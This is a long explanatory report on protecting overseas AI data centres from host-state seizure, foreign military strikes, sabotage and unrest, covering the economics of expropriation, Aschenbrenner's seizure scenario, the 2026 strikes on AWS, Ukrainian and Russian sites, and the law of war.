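# Protecting AI data centres from state seizure, sabotage and unrest, and how far diplomatic assurances can be relied on

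## What is an AI cluster, and what can go wrong with one built in an unstable place?

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips, networked to work on one task, together with the building, power and cooling they need. Technology companies use clusters to develop and run AI systems, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Most clusters are in the United States, but others are being built or planned in countries where the government could seize them, an enemy state could bomb them or a crowd could force them to close. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

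Two governments have a say over such a site. The host state is the country where it stands, and the home state is the country of the company that owns or operates the data centre or its chips. The owner cannot move the site, so it relies on promises from the host state, treaties, insurance, technical locks on the chips, air defence and spare capacity elsewhere. The value of these protections depends first on what could be lost.

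### What a cluster does, and what stops when a part fails

A cluster does two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model over weeks or months, as the chips process huge quantities of data and adjust the numbers that make up the model, called weights. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) likens training to the long batch jobs of scientific supercomputers and contrasts it with interactive services. Inference is interactive, because users are waiting for the answers. If inference stops, the company can send the requests to another site that has spare chips, whereas a halt in training stops a single job across the whole cluster.

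The chips sit in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's standard AI rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Losing a few chips does little harm, because the software can drop a failed machine from a running job.

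The network between the chips is more easily disrupted. In the main phase of training, 100,000 or more chips may compute each step together and then exchange results, so they all have to wait for the slowest transfer. At that scale, even rare faults happen often. If each link from a chip's network card to its switch fails once in five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, the first failure among 100,000 links comes after about 26 minutes (43,800 ÷ 100,000 hours). *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between chips, cites a similar estimate and warns that one failed component can halt an entire job.

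That warning now needs some qualification. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the network in OpenAI and Microsoft's largest training clusters, which spreads traffic over many paths and stops using a broken one within tens of microseconds. Jobs there survive many faults that used to stop them. This redundancy protects against scattered faults, but I would not expect it to help much when a whole hall or its power feed fails.

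*AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating cluster failures, explains that each training task periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, to storage that survives a crash, and that operators restart the job from there on other machines. A training run can therefore continue after losing the building it began in, if the owner keeps recent checkpoints elsewhere and, which is harder, has another cluster big enough to load them onto.

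Without electricity, everything stops at once. Large sites take power from the grid, their own gas turbines, or both, and keep diesel generators as backup. The plans for one of Anthropic's data centres include 238 diesel generators. Restarting also takes time because, as Araujo and colleagues note, operators have to ramp up a big training job slowly to avoid destabilising the grid.

Cooling matters nearly as much. Liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to water, which releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. If any of these steps fails, the chips overheat and the operator has to slow them down or switch them off. The chillers are too big to hide, and analysts at Epoch AI look for them in satellite images to find data centres.

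These supporting systems are cheap next to the chips. Generators and turbines make up about 6% of the cost of a site, transformers 5% and cooling 4%, according to figures from the investment firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Yet losing any of them can idle the rest of the site. Large transformers are the worst to lose because buyers in North America wait more than two years for one on average, and sometimes five, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

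Cutting the fibre links that connect a site to the outside world ends inference for outside users, though a training job whose data is already on site could in principle continue. Gulf sites depend partly on undersea cables that run through narrow straits. The failure of four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*.

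Unlike the other items on the list, the weights are only data, so an owner with a second copy does not lose them if a disk burns. But anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the weights must be on site for both training and inference.

A cluster also depends on staff who can reach it to make repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses that record to argue that a cluster on the seabed would need either very difficult repairs or massive redundancy. A cluster on land has a similar problem if its technicians have left the country or cannot get past a roadblock.

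### What it costs, and where the clusters are

A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Building a gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives an estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Some of the disagreement between published figures may come from whether they count server power or total facility power.

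Most of the money goes on computing equipment. Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts the share at about 80% of capital spending. Epoch AI's figures, $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else, put it at about two-thirds. On either estimate, most of the value a host state could seize is in equipment that owners replace every three to six years.

In 2025, about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14% were in China, according to an estimate given by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Those figures are more than a year old, and several projects that could change them are in the Gulf.

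### Why companies build abroad

The main attraction is getting electricity soon. In late 2024 the news site Transformer reported forecasts that AI data centres worldwide would need another 130 GW by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. Comparing global demand with one country's supply overstates the shortage, but connecting a large site to an American grid can still take years, and permits and local opposition can add to the wait. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and quick permits, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States close behind the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for speed.

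They also offer money. According to Brookings, Gulf sovereign wealth funds have invested in AI infrastructure at a time when several developers depend on private capital. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

Being near customers is a weaker reason for choosing a site than it may seem. Brookings notes that training can happen almost anywhere, but that inference is sensitive to delay and can perform better close to users. Epoch AI's calculations suggest that the delay rarely matters for language models, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand words. Delay matters more for self-driving cars and some games.

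Two Gulf projects come up often in this debate. The first is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 leads and which could reach 5 GW. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster whose first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026 (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), though people often attribute the full 5 GW to Stargate UAE. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. OpenAI is to take a fifth of the capacity, though Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that it had not yet signed a lease.

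The second is Humain, a Saudi company launched in May 2025 and chaired by the crown prince, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund holds 51% of it and that the oil company Saudi Aramco has held the other 49% since November 2026. Humain wants about 3 GW of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, but its contracts so far are much smaller. Its first foreign anchor customer, the cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary framework for up to 50 MW, to come into service in stages from late 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

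Humain belongs to the Saudi state and a state-controlled oil company, so it doesn't fit neatly into the usual case of a government seizing a foreigner's factory. When the landlord is already a state-backed local company, the foreign tenant's chips, model weights, prepaid rent and right to keep using the site are at risk.

### Six ways to lose a 1 GW site

Imagine a 1 GW site in a friendly but insecure country. An American company owns and runs the chips, and a state-owned firm owns the buildings and sells the company power. The company uses half the halls to train a new model and the other half to answer customers' requests. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 100,000 Nvidia chips need a little over 200 MW. At the same ratio, the imagined site would hold nearly half a million chips.

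Epoch AI estimates that an American site of this size costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Multiplying Epoch's inputs for load, overhead and electricity price gives an energy bill of only about $0.6 billion, so shutting the site down saves its owner little.

| Kind of loss | Who acts | What the owner loses | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by the host state | The government, by decree, court order or police | Control and income, perhaps the weights | Yes, if the government hands the site back while the chips are still useful |
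| Attack by a third state | A foreign military or its proxies | Buildings, power and cooling equipment, chips, possibly lives | Only by rebuilding |
| Covert sabotage | Often unknown | Computing time, and confidence in the equipment | Usually, once someone finds the cause |
| Unrest | Crowds, strikers or armed groups | Access to the site, and operating time | Usually, unless there is fire or looting |
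| Coerced access | The host's courts or security services, or whoever can threaten the staff | The secrecy of data or weights | No |
| Slow dependence | Nobody on any particular day | The freedom to leave or to refuse demands | Only by building capacity elsewhere |

A takeover and a missile strike can cost the owner the same income, but a takeover leaves the machines intact, so the two sides have something to bargain over. Delay still hurts the owner, because if the government returns the site after four years, the company gets back its buildings but many of the chips are near the end of their useful life. Expropriation, the legal term for a state's taking of private property, can also happen gradually. In what lawyers call creeping expropriation, a series of taxes, permit refusals and forced partnerships deprives the owner of control or value without any formal taking.

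A strike may destroy a cluster, leaving nothing to return to its owner. Epoch AI found that the large American sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, and a country at war is unlikely to build as fast. According to Brookings, no agreement with the host state can guarantee a site's physical safety, because the attacker is not a party to it.

Sabotage is harder to recognise. When a cluster breaks down every few hours in normal use, deliberate damage can easily pass for an ordinary fault. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* lists silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without raising an error, as a critical challenge even when it is accidental. The owner of the imaginary site could go back to a checkpoint saved before the trouble began, but would first have to work out when it began.

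Unrest can disrupt a cluster without damaging any machines. If technicians cannot get in for two weeks, faults pile up, and training probably stops well before inference, which can continue on fewer chips.

Coerced access could go unnoticed by customers if an official with an order, or a security service pressuring an engineer with family in the country, obtained a copy of the model weights without interrupting service. Brookings observes that even close allies may have laws that compel companies to disclose data. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND told Transformer in 2024 that he expected weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad. He was making a forecast, not reporting a theft, but the theft of weights would be harder to reverse than the seizure of a building, because nobody can prove that they have kept no copy.

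Slow dependence is the vaguest of the six risks and the easiest to dismiss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the host country to an oil exporter. Even with a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power, it could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to switch that share off. At its full 5 GW, the Abu Dhabi campus would equal between a sixth and a quarter of the 20 to 30 GW that Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need by late 2027.

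The host also depends on the home state. Humain needs American export approval for its Nvidia chips, and a cluster that gets no new chips falls behind within a few years. But a host that controls the electricity can shut the site down within hours.

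## How could a host government take over a cluster, and what would it gain?

A host government that wants to use a foreign company's cluster, rather than just switch it off, can take control in several ways. These differ in how openly the government must act and in whether the engineers keep working there afterwards.

### Ways to take control

Formal nationalisation is the most open way to take over a cluster. The government passes a law or decree that transfers the site to the state, then sends in new managers, with police if the existing managers object. It may pay compensation, though perhaps years later and less than the owner thinks fair. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 note to investors from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes nationalisation as unusual in established markets but possible where governments have nationalised infrastructure before.

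A decree seizing a Gulf data centre might transfer less than expected. According to *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025), developers there mostly hold long-term rights to use the land rather than owning it, and investors may leave chip purchases to an American parent company. If the parent also owns the chips, the government couldn't get them by seizing the local subsidiary and would have to take the American company's property directly.

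A forced sale can give the state the same control through a contract. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers list pressure to sell to a domestic company, as a condition of staying open, among the indirect kinds of interference that are more common than outright seizure. A court or regulator can also appoint a manager, who decides whose workloads the chips run. Staff and suppliers may well stay, because the company is formally still trading. If a state fund already has a stake in the project, the state may not need a new manager, because according to Hajjaji such funds can hold a right of consent over key operating decisions.

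In an emergency requisition, the government temporarily takes over the use of property while the owner keeps the title, as armies have long done with ships and lorries. An order might reserve every hall of a cluster for government work until a war ends. Because chips become outdated so quickly, the owner could lose much of their value even though the requisition is temporary.

The government can also leave the owner in charge and pressure it to comply by cutting the site's power allowance, letting a permit lapse or no longer issuing visas to the engineers who replace failed parts. Saudi Arabia and the UAE require companies to employ local nationals, including in a growing number of technical jobs, and Hajjaji warns that the penalties for breaking such rules can include suspension of a business licence. An official who wanted to close a site might therefore already have a recorded breach to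 use as grounds.

Most such rules have ordinary purposes. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their energy use, and Ireland's regulator halted new grid connections for them around Dublin in 2021, as Quinn Emanuel recounts. Neither country was trying to gain control of chips, but a government with that aim could use the same powers, and outsiders would at first struggle to tell the difference.

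A legal order for access is narrower. A court or security service tells the company to hand over data or change how it runs the service. Some Gulf rules require companies to store certain health, financial and government data in the country, so an order there would have data to cover. But the order can only produce data that the people served with it can decrypt, so it matters where the owner keeps the keys.

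Armed occupation is the quickest way to take over a cluster. The troops might be acting for the government, for whoever has just overthrown it or for an invading army. They would have the machines within hours, but not the administrators' passwords, and the engineers might have fled or might refuse to help. An owner who sees soldiers on the security cameras also has good reason to wipe or disable whatever it can reach from abroad.

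### What the new controller would have

Suppose the government ends up in control of the 1 GW site from the previous section, with nearly half a million chips.

| Asset | What the government gets | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors to run, or to remove and sell | Replacements, and access to the next generation |
| Buildings, power and cooling | A working site, parts of which the state may already own | Specialised spares from foreign manufacturers |
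| Running capacity | Computing time for its own work | Engineers who know the system, software updates, the makers' support |
| Model weights | A finished model, if it can decrypt them | The developer's know-how, and later versions of the model |
| Control of the service | Something to bargain with | Any hold over an owner who has moved the work elsewhere |

According to Brookings, separate data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's dinner-plate-sized processor is much harder to steal. A government that sold the chips would get some money quickly but lose the cluster.

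A host government would find it harder to run the cluster than to take possession of it. If interruptions were as frequent per chip as in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a job across half a million chips would stop about every six minutes. Enough interruptions require new parts that technicians would soon be stripping some racks to repair others. Existing software would keep working without the maker's updates, but nobody would be fixing its faults. Large training jobs would probably become impractical first.

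Unlike the hardware, a copy of the weights is complete on the first day and needs no spare parts. Physical possession also makes the weights easier to steal. An attacker who can touch the hardware can try to work out secret keys from its power use or electrical emissions, a method called a side-channel attack. If that fails, the government could still use the half a million chips to run models with published weights, but it wouldn't have the model that made the site worth seizing.

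### Why a host's leverage grows once the money is spent

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called the underlying problem the obsolescing bargain, because the terms that attract an investor go out of date once its money is sunk. Before a company invests, it can choose among countries, so governments compete for it with cheap land and low taxes. Once the company has built a mine or a refinery, it cannot move it, and the host can demand higher taxes, a share of the business or all of it. The pressure tends to grow if the project is more profitable than expected or if local firms learn to do the work themselves.

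Quinn Emanuel applies the same reasoning to AI data centres. A software company can move its staff or computing jobs, but a campus that depends on one grid connection, one water supply and one set of permits cannot move.

Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, find that Vernon's account explained the seizures of mines and oil fields in the 1970s fairly well, but that tests on manufacturers gave much weaker results. One study of foreign carmakers in Mexico found the reverse of what Vernon predicted. The government was strongest at the start, when the companies wanted access to the Mexican market, and grew weaker as they became tied to local suppliers and kept offering new technology. A study of foreign companies in India found that those with more advanced technology were better at keeping their terms over the long run. Eden and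 colleagues explain that a company can stop the bargain from turning against it by continuing to bring in things the host wants.

An AI cluster is as immobile as a mine, but it depends on its suppliers more than most factories do. It needs new chips every few years, and the company decides each time whether to send them. The host government's leverage is therefore greatest just after a delivery and shrinks as the next one approaches.

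### When would seizure pay?

A government acting on material interest alone would seize a cluster if:

> value of use over the chips' remaining life > sanctions and lost reputation + forgone rent, tax and new chips

Suppose equipment accounts for $40 billion (80%) of a site's $50 billion total. If the owner writes it off evenly over five years, the equipment loses $8 billion of value a year. Suppose the government, if it seized the site, would be short of parts and engineers and so would get only half of the equipment's remaining value after running costs. Suppose also that the site brings the host $2 billion a year in rent, tax and profit on electricity, and that an owner left alone would refit the halls once and stay for ten years in total.

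| Age of the chips when seized | Value left | Value to the government, at half | Rent, tax and power profit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 year | $32 billion | $16 billion | $18 billion |
| 2 years | $24 billion | $12 billion | $16 billion |
| 3 years | $16 billion | $8 billion | $14 billion |
| 4 years | $8 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |

On these figures, seizure breaks even only on the day the chips arrive and becomes less worthwhile every year, even before counting any sanctions, damage to the country's reputation or loss of new chips. This is mainly because chips become obsolete quickly. An oil field worth $40 billion that ran down evenly over 30 years would still hold about $35 billion after four years, compared with $8 billion for the chips.

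The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the $2 billion a year is only a guess. If the figure were $1 billion, seizing year-old chips would put the government $7 billion ahead before sanctions. If the government could run the site as well as the owner did, it would be $14 billion ahead even at $2 billion a year. A state with hundreds of billions invested abroad could lose that much through frozen assets or higher borrowing costs, but a poorer and more isolated state might not. The table also treats a dollar of rent in year nine as equal to a dollar today, which understates the temptation to seize the site.

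A desperate government would weigh the gains and losses differently. A ruler who expects to lose power within two years would compare perhaps $8 billion of computing (half the value, for two years) with $4 billion of lost income, and the sanctions may fall on his successor.

The loss of new chips is the hardest loss to estimate, and for the Gulf it may be the largest. Under the framework that the United States and the UAE announced in May 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*), about as many as the imagined 1 GW site holds. Some of the imports would belong to foreign tenants, but a government that seized the site would still gain only about a year's supply and put every later year's supply at risk.

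### Aschenbrenner's warning

The best-known argument that a government might seize a cluster anyway comes from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the clusters then being planned to train and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of people such as researchers and engineers. He expected them to produce far more capable systems soon afterwards, and thought this would decide which countries were militarily dominant. If so, a dictatorship with American clusters on its soil might seize them when the race became close, steal the weights and perhaps pass them to China, or it might just threaten to do so. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the AGI data centre there to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

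In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner gave a rough estimate of what a seizure could mean. If a quarter of the computing power were in Middle Eastern dictatorships and they seized it, the rest of the world would have only three times as much as they did. He said this ratio mattered because if the larger side could run 100 million AI researchers, the smaller could run 33 million, which might be enough to design new biological weapons. He also doubted that limiting a site to inference would help much, because some kinds of training look a lot like inference and an owner can later connect separate sites.

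His scenario changes both sides of the inequality. The computing would be worth far more than its commercial price if rulers believed that the country's safety depended on it. Even a threefold increase would raise the value of year-old chips, at half use, from $16 billion to $48 billion. Scarcity could also raise their value. Dwarkesh Patel later discussed with the chip analyst Dylan Patel how computing prices would rise if the leading AI companies outbid everyone else. On the other side, a home state that has already stopped exporting chips, because of a war or because it wants them all itself, can no longer threaten to stop. Rapid obsolescence would offer little protection either, since a government that expects the contest to be over within a year doesn't much care what the chips will be worth in five years.

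### The replies

One answer to Aschenbrenner is that the Gulf states depend on American supply. Transformer reported in 2024 that American companies design and sell almost all AI chips. Washington had shown that it was willing to withhold them, since Microsoft was still waiting that September for licences to ship components for its project with G42. G42 promised to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers, apparently to ease American concerns. Some organisations in the UAE have gone further and asked their engineers not to use Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnected's *AI in the United Arab Emirates*. FAI's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) lists Nvidia and Cisco, which make the chips and much of the networking equipment, as partners in the Abu Dhabi campus, so seizing it would harm the companies that supply it.

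Aschenbrenner conceded to Patel that the UAE on its own was not competitive, because it had no leading AI company and money is hard to turn into progress. Seized chips would therefore be less useful to it unless it also had the model weights and the methods used to produce them. He saw some merit in the argument that Gulf states would turn to China if rejected, and suggested sharing AI products and older models with them while keeping the most advanced work in democracies.

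The dependence argument is convincing in ordinary times. It is weaker in the crisis Aschenbrenner had in mind, because it assumes that supplies are still arriving and that the host has no other supplier. If China could offer enough good chips, the host would lose less by breaking with Washington.

The other answer is that the Gulf states have honoured their commitments to investors. They have spent decades attracting foreign money, and none is publicly known to have seized a foreign company's AI cluster. Quinn Emanuel puts Microsoft's commitment to AI infrastructure in the UAE alone at $15.2 billion. Even after the Iranian strikes of March 2026, DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026) predicted that American-led investment would stay resilient over the long term. This is decent evidence about how these governments treat investors when both sides are making money. But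 the Gulf has had large AI clusters for only a short time, and not yet during a serious break with Washington.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds his essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It notes that Washington has since loosened export controls and backed commercial deals, whereas he expected tighter security. But he predicted seizure only if the race became desperate, so a few years without one since 2024 don't count heavily against the prediction.

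### Leverage without seizure

Most host governments would do better by threatening to cut a cluster's power than by seizing it. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so a month without power would waste around $700 million of the owner's money, in addition to losing it customers. If the host earns $2 billion a year from the site, it would give up about $170 million over the same month. It would also keep the engineers and the prospect of new chips, and it could blame the outage on a grid problem.

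The host might not have to make the threat. A company with a tenth of its capacity in one country will consider that country's reaction before refusing a request, which Aschenbrenner described as the country having a seat at the table. The researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the United States has less influence over whether people use computing power responsibly as more of it moves abroad. The host also gains more say over copyright, safety rules and who may use the chips.

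The owner can resist the host's demands as long as it can operate elsewhere. Eden and colleagues cite oil companies in Canada that helped to defeat an unwelcome energy policy by cancelling new investments and moving their rigs out of the country. A cloud company can't move its data halls, but it can cancel the next phase of construction and serve its customers from other sites. If those sites are full, the host can demand much more.

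## What have military attacks on data centres shown?

In 2026, armies attacked data centres with bombs and drones in two wars, one with Iran and one between Russia and Ukraine. These attacks leave damage that no agreement can undo, whereas a host government that cuts a cluster's power can restore it.

### The strikes of 1 March

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE with Shahed 136 drones, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Another drone came down near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. All three were part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to companies and governments.

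A drone strike can ruin servers without hitting them directly. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* reported that AWS told customers the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply, and that putting out the fires had in some cases caused water damage.

The outage soon affected services used by the public. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruptions at the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and several large UAE banks. AWS advised customers to move their work out of the region and warned that repairs would take a long time.

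Accounts differ on how severe the disruption was. AP called it localised and limited compared with earlier software faults at AWS, which had taken down services around the world. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* described moderate damage but extensive disruption. Both descriptions can be right, since physical damage doesn't spread the way a software fault does, but a bank in Abu Dhabi that kept all its systems in the local region had nothing left to run them on.

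Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility (Desmarais, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. The Bahrain case is less clear, because the drone may have been aimed at something else nearby.

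### Why the spare zones did not help

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that a fire or power failure in one zone leaves the others running. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones and one zone in Bahrain.

Suppose each of three zones normally runs at two-thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at full capacity. If two fail, the third can do only half of the region's work, and customers who kept their data in the lost zones may not be able to reach it.

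This design works well against accidents, because unrelated accidents rarely coincide. If each zone had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being down on any given day, and the causes were independent, at least two of the three would be down together about once in 900 years. That estimate does not hold in a war, because an attacker can send drones to every zone on the same night.

Putting the zones further apart would slow communication between them. According to AP, the zones in an AWS region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, with very fast links between them. A bank can then record each payment in two zones at once without making its customers wait. But 100 kilometres is a short distance for a drone that has already crossed the Gulf, and the guards, fences and cameras at the sites were there to stop intruders on the ground, not drones.

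### From outage to permanent loss

Two days after the first strikes, AWS said its recovery work in the UAE was making progress. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

Attacks resumed in July, weeks after a ceasefire. The IRGC claimed to have destroyed the AWS site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in response to alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant that Iran was building. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) notes that Amazon had already moved its operations out in early April. The attack therefore probably interrupted few operations.

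The claim of total destruction remains unproven. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Bloomberg News examined European satellite images that showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar, but not its extent. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs the Askar building, ICTbusiness reported. An attack on an American company's equipment can therefore also destroy a local company's property.

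On 15 September, AWS announced that it had permanently lost data that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones, or only in the Bahrain region. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the redundancy could absorb. AWS said most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them.

Many customers also lost data permanently in a 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg because their backups were in the same building, according to DW. In Bahrain, even copies in separate buildings were not enough if all of them were in that one small country.

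In mid-September, The Wall Street Journal reported that damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. AWS said that it was replacing equipment in the UAE and would give an update in the coming months. Work was continuing on the other two UAE zones, including one that AWS had not listed among the zones lost in March, and on infrastructure that the zones share. AWS said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027, at least ten months after the first strike. That site was attacked several times, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the first drone would have caused alone.

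Besides Amazon, the attacks affected the London-based developer Pure Data Centre Group, which paused new investment in the region after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites, according to *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026).

### Attacks in Iran, Ukraine and Russia

Data centres in Iran were also attacked. On 11 March, a strike hit one in Tehran linked to the state-owned Bank Sepah. CSIS says the centre held salary data for the IRGC and the Iranian army, and the strike disrupted their pay. The bank's online services also went down, at least for a time. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites the nonprofit Holistic Resilience as saying that American and Israeli strikes hit at least two data centres in Tehran.

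Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites more heavily in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interpreted this as a search for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Morales (2026) reported in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* that the September attacks left 100,000 households without internet.

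Attacks on data centres in cities can be deadly, although some analysts regard data centres as attractive targets partly because attacks on them tend to kill few people and so draw less condemnation. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that a strike on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child.

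The effect on customers depended on what the owner had done beforehand. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. The company's president described the attack to Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*

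The Russian campaign has continued. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report, lists at least six Kyiv data centres that Russia says it hit in September and early October, followed by one in Dnipro on 2 December. The extent of the damage in Dnipro was unknown when CNews published.

Ukraine started to retaliate on 8 October. Its drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026) reported that payments, deliveries and taxi apps slowed or failed for thousands of businesses and households. An unnamed senior official told the outlet that Ukraine wanted to show it could respond in kind.

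The attacks on the Yandex sites are the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when an army attacks AI computing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips, and that two of the sites combined AI work with ordinary cloud services. The A100 dates from 2020, but sanctions would make it hard for Russia to replace. It is unclear how many of the chips survived. The researcher Oleg Shakirov told mitk.am that nobody really knew how bad the damage was, but that it was probably substantial because two of the three sites were still offline.

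On 14 October, Ukrainian drones struck a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, at Balakovo in the Saratov region. Sberbank confirmed the hit but said all its services were working normally, according to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing*. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, so the bank may have lost expensive equipment and many months of work without any interruption to its services.

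The attacks came when Russia had little computing capacity to spare. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that customers were already using nearly 90% of the country's cloud resources. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* reported that President Putin had ordered private data centres to set aside 10% of their capacity for Russian information services. Owners can keep using the reserved share until a government commission asks for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over.

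That is a mild form of the emergency requisition described in the previous section. It suggests that a host government could take part of an owner's capacity because an enemy had bombed somebody else's data centre.

Together, these reports identify about 20 sites attacked in 2026, but the total depends on the rules for counting. A count could include or exclude the damage in Bahrain in March, which came from a near miss, and could treat a second strike on the same site as a new attack or not. Several of the Ukrainian sites are included on the basis of Russian claims, and MiroHost's building may be among them under another name. The reports show more clearly that both sides attacked data centres in each of two wars, with no sign by December that the attacks had stopped.

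### When may an army attack a data centre?

The main rule is in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war. Armies may attack only military objectives, and an object has to pass two tests to be one:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

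Anything else is a civilian object. If there is doubt about whether something that normally serves civilians has a military use, the attacker must presume it is civilian. Iran and the United States have signed the protocol but never ratified it. Most lawyers still regard this definition as binding on every state.

Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told mitk.am that an attacker may have grounds to treat a data centre as a military objective if it knows the centre stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools. It isn't enough that an enemy company owns the centre.

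Many data centres serve both armies and civilians. A building that houses a bank's records and an army's targeting software can become a military objective because of the software. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is less agreement on how to weigh lost records or a fortnight without card payments than on how to weigh deaths and ruined homes.

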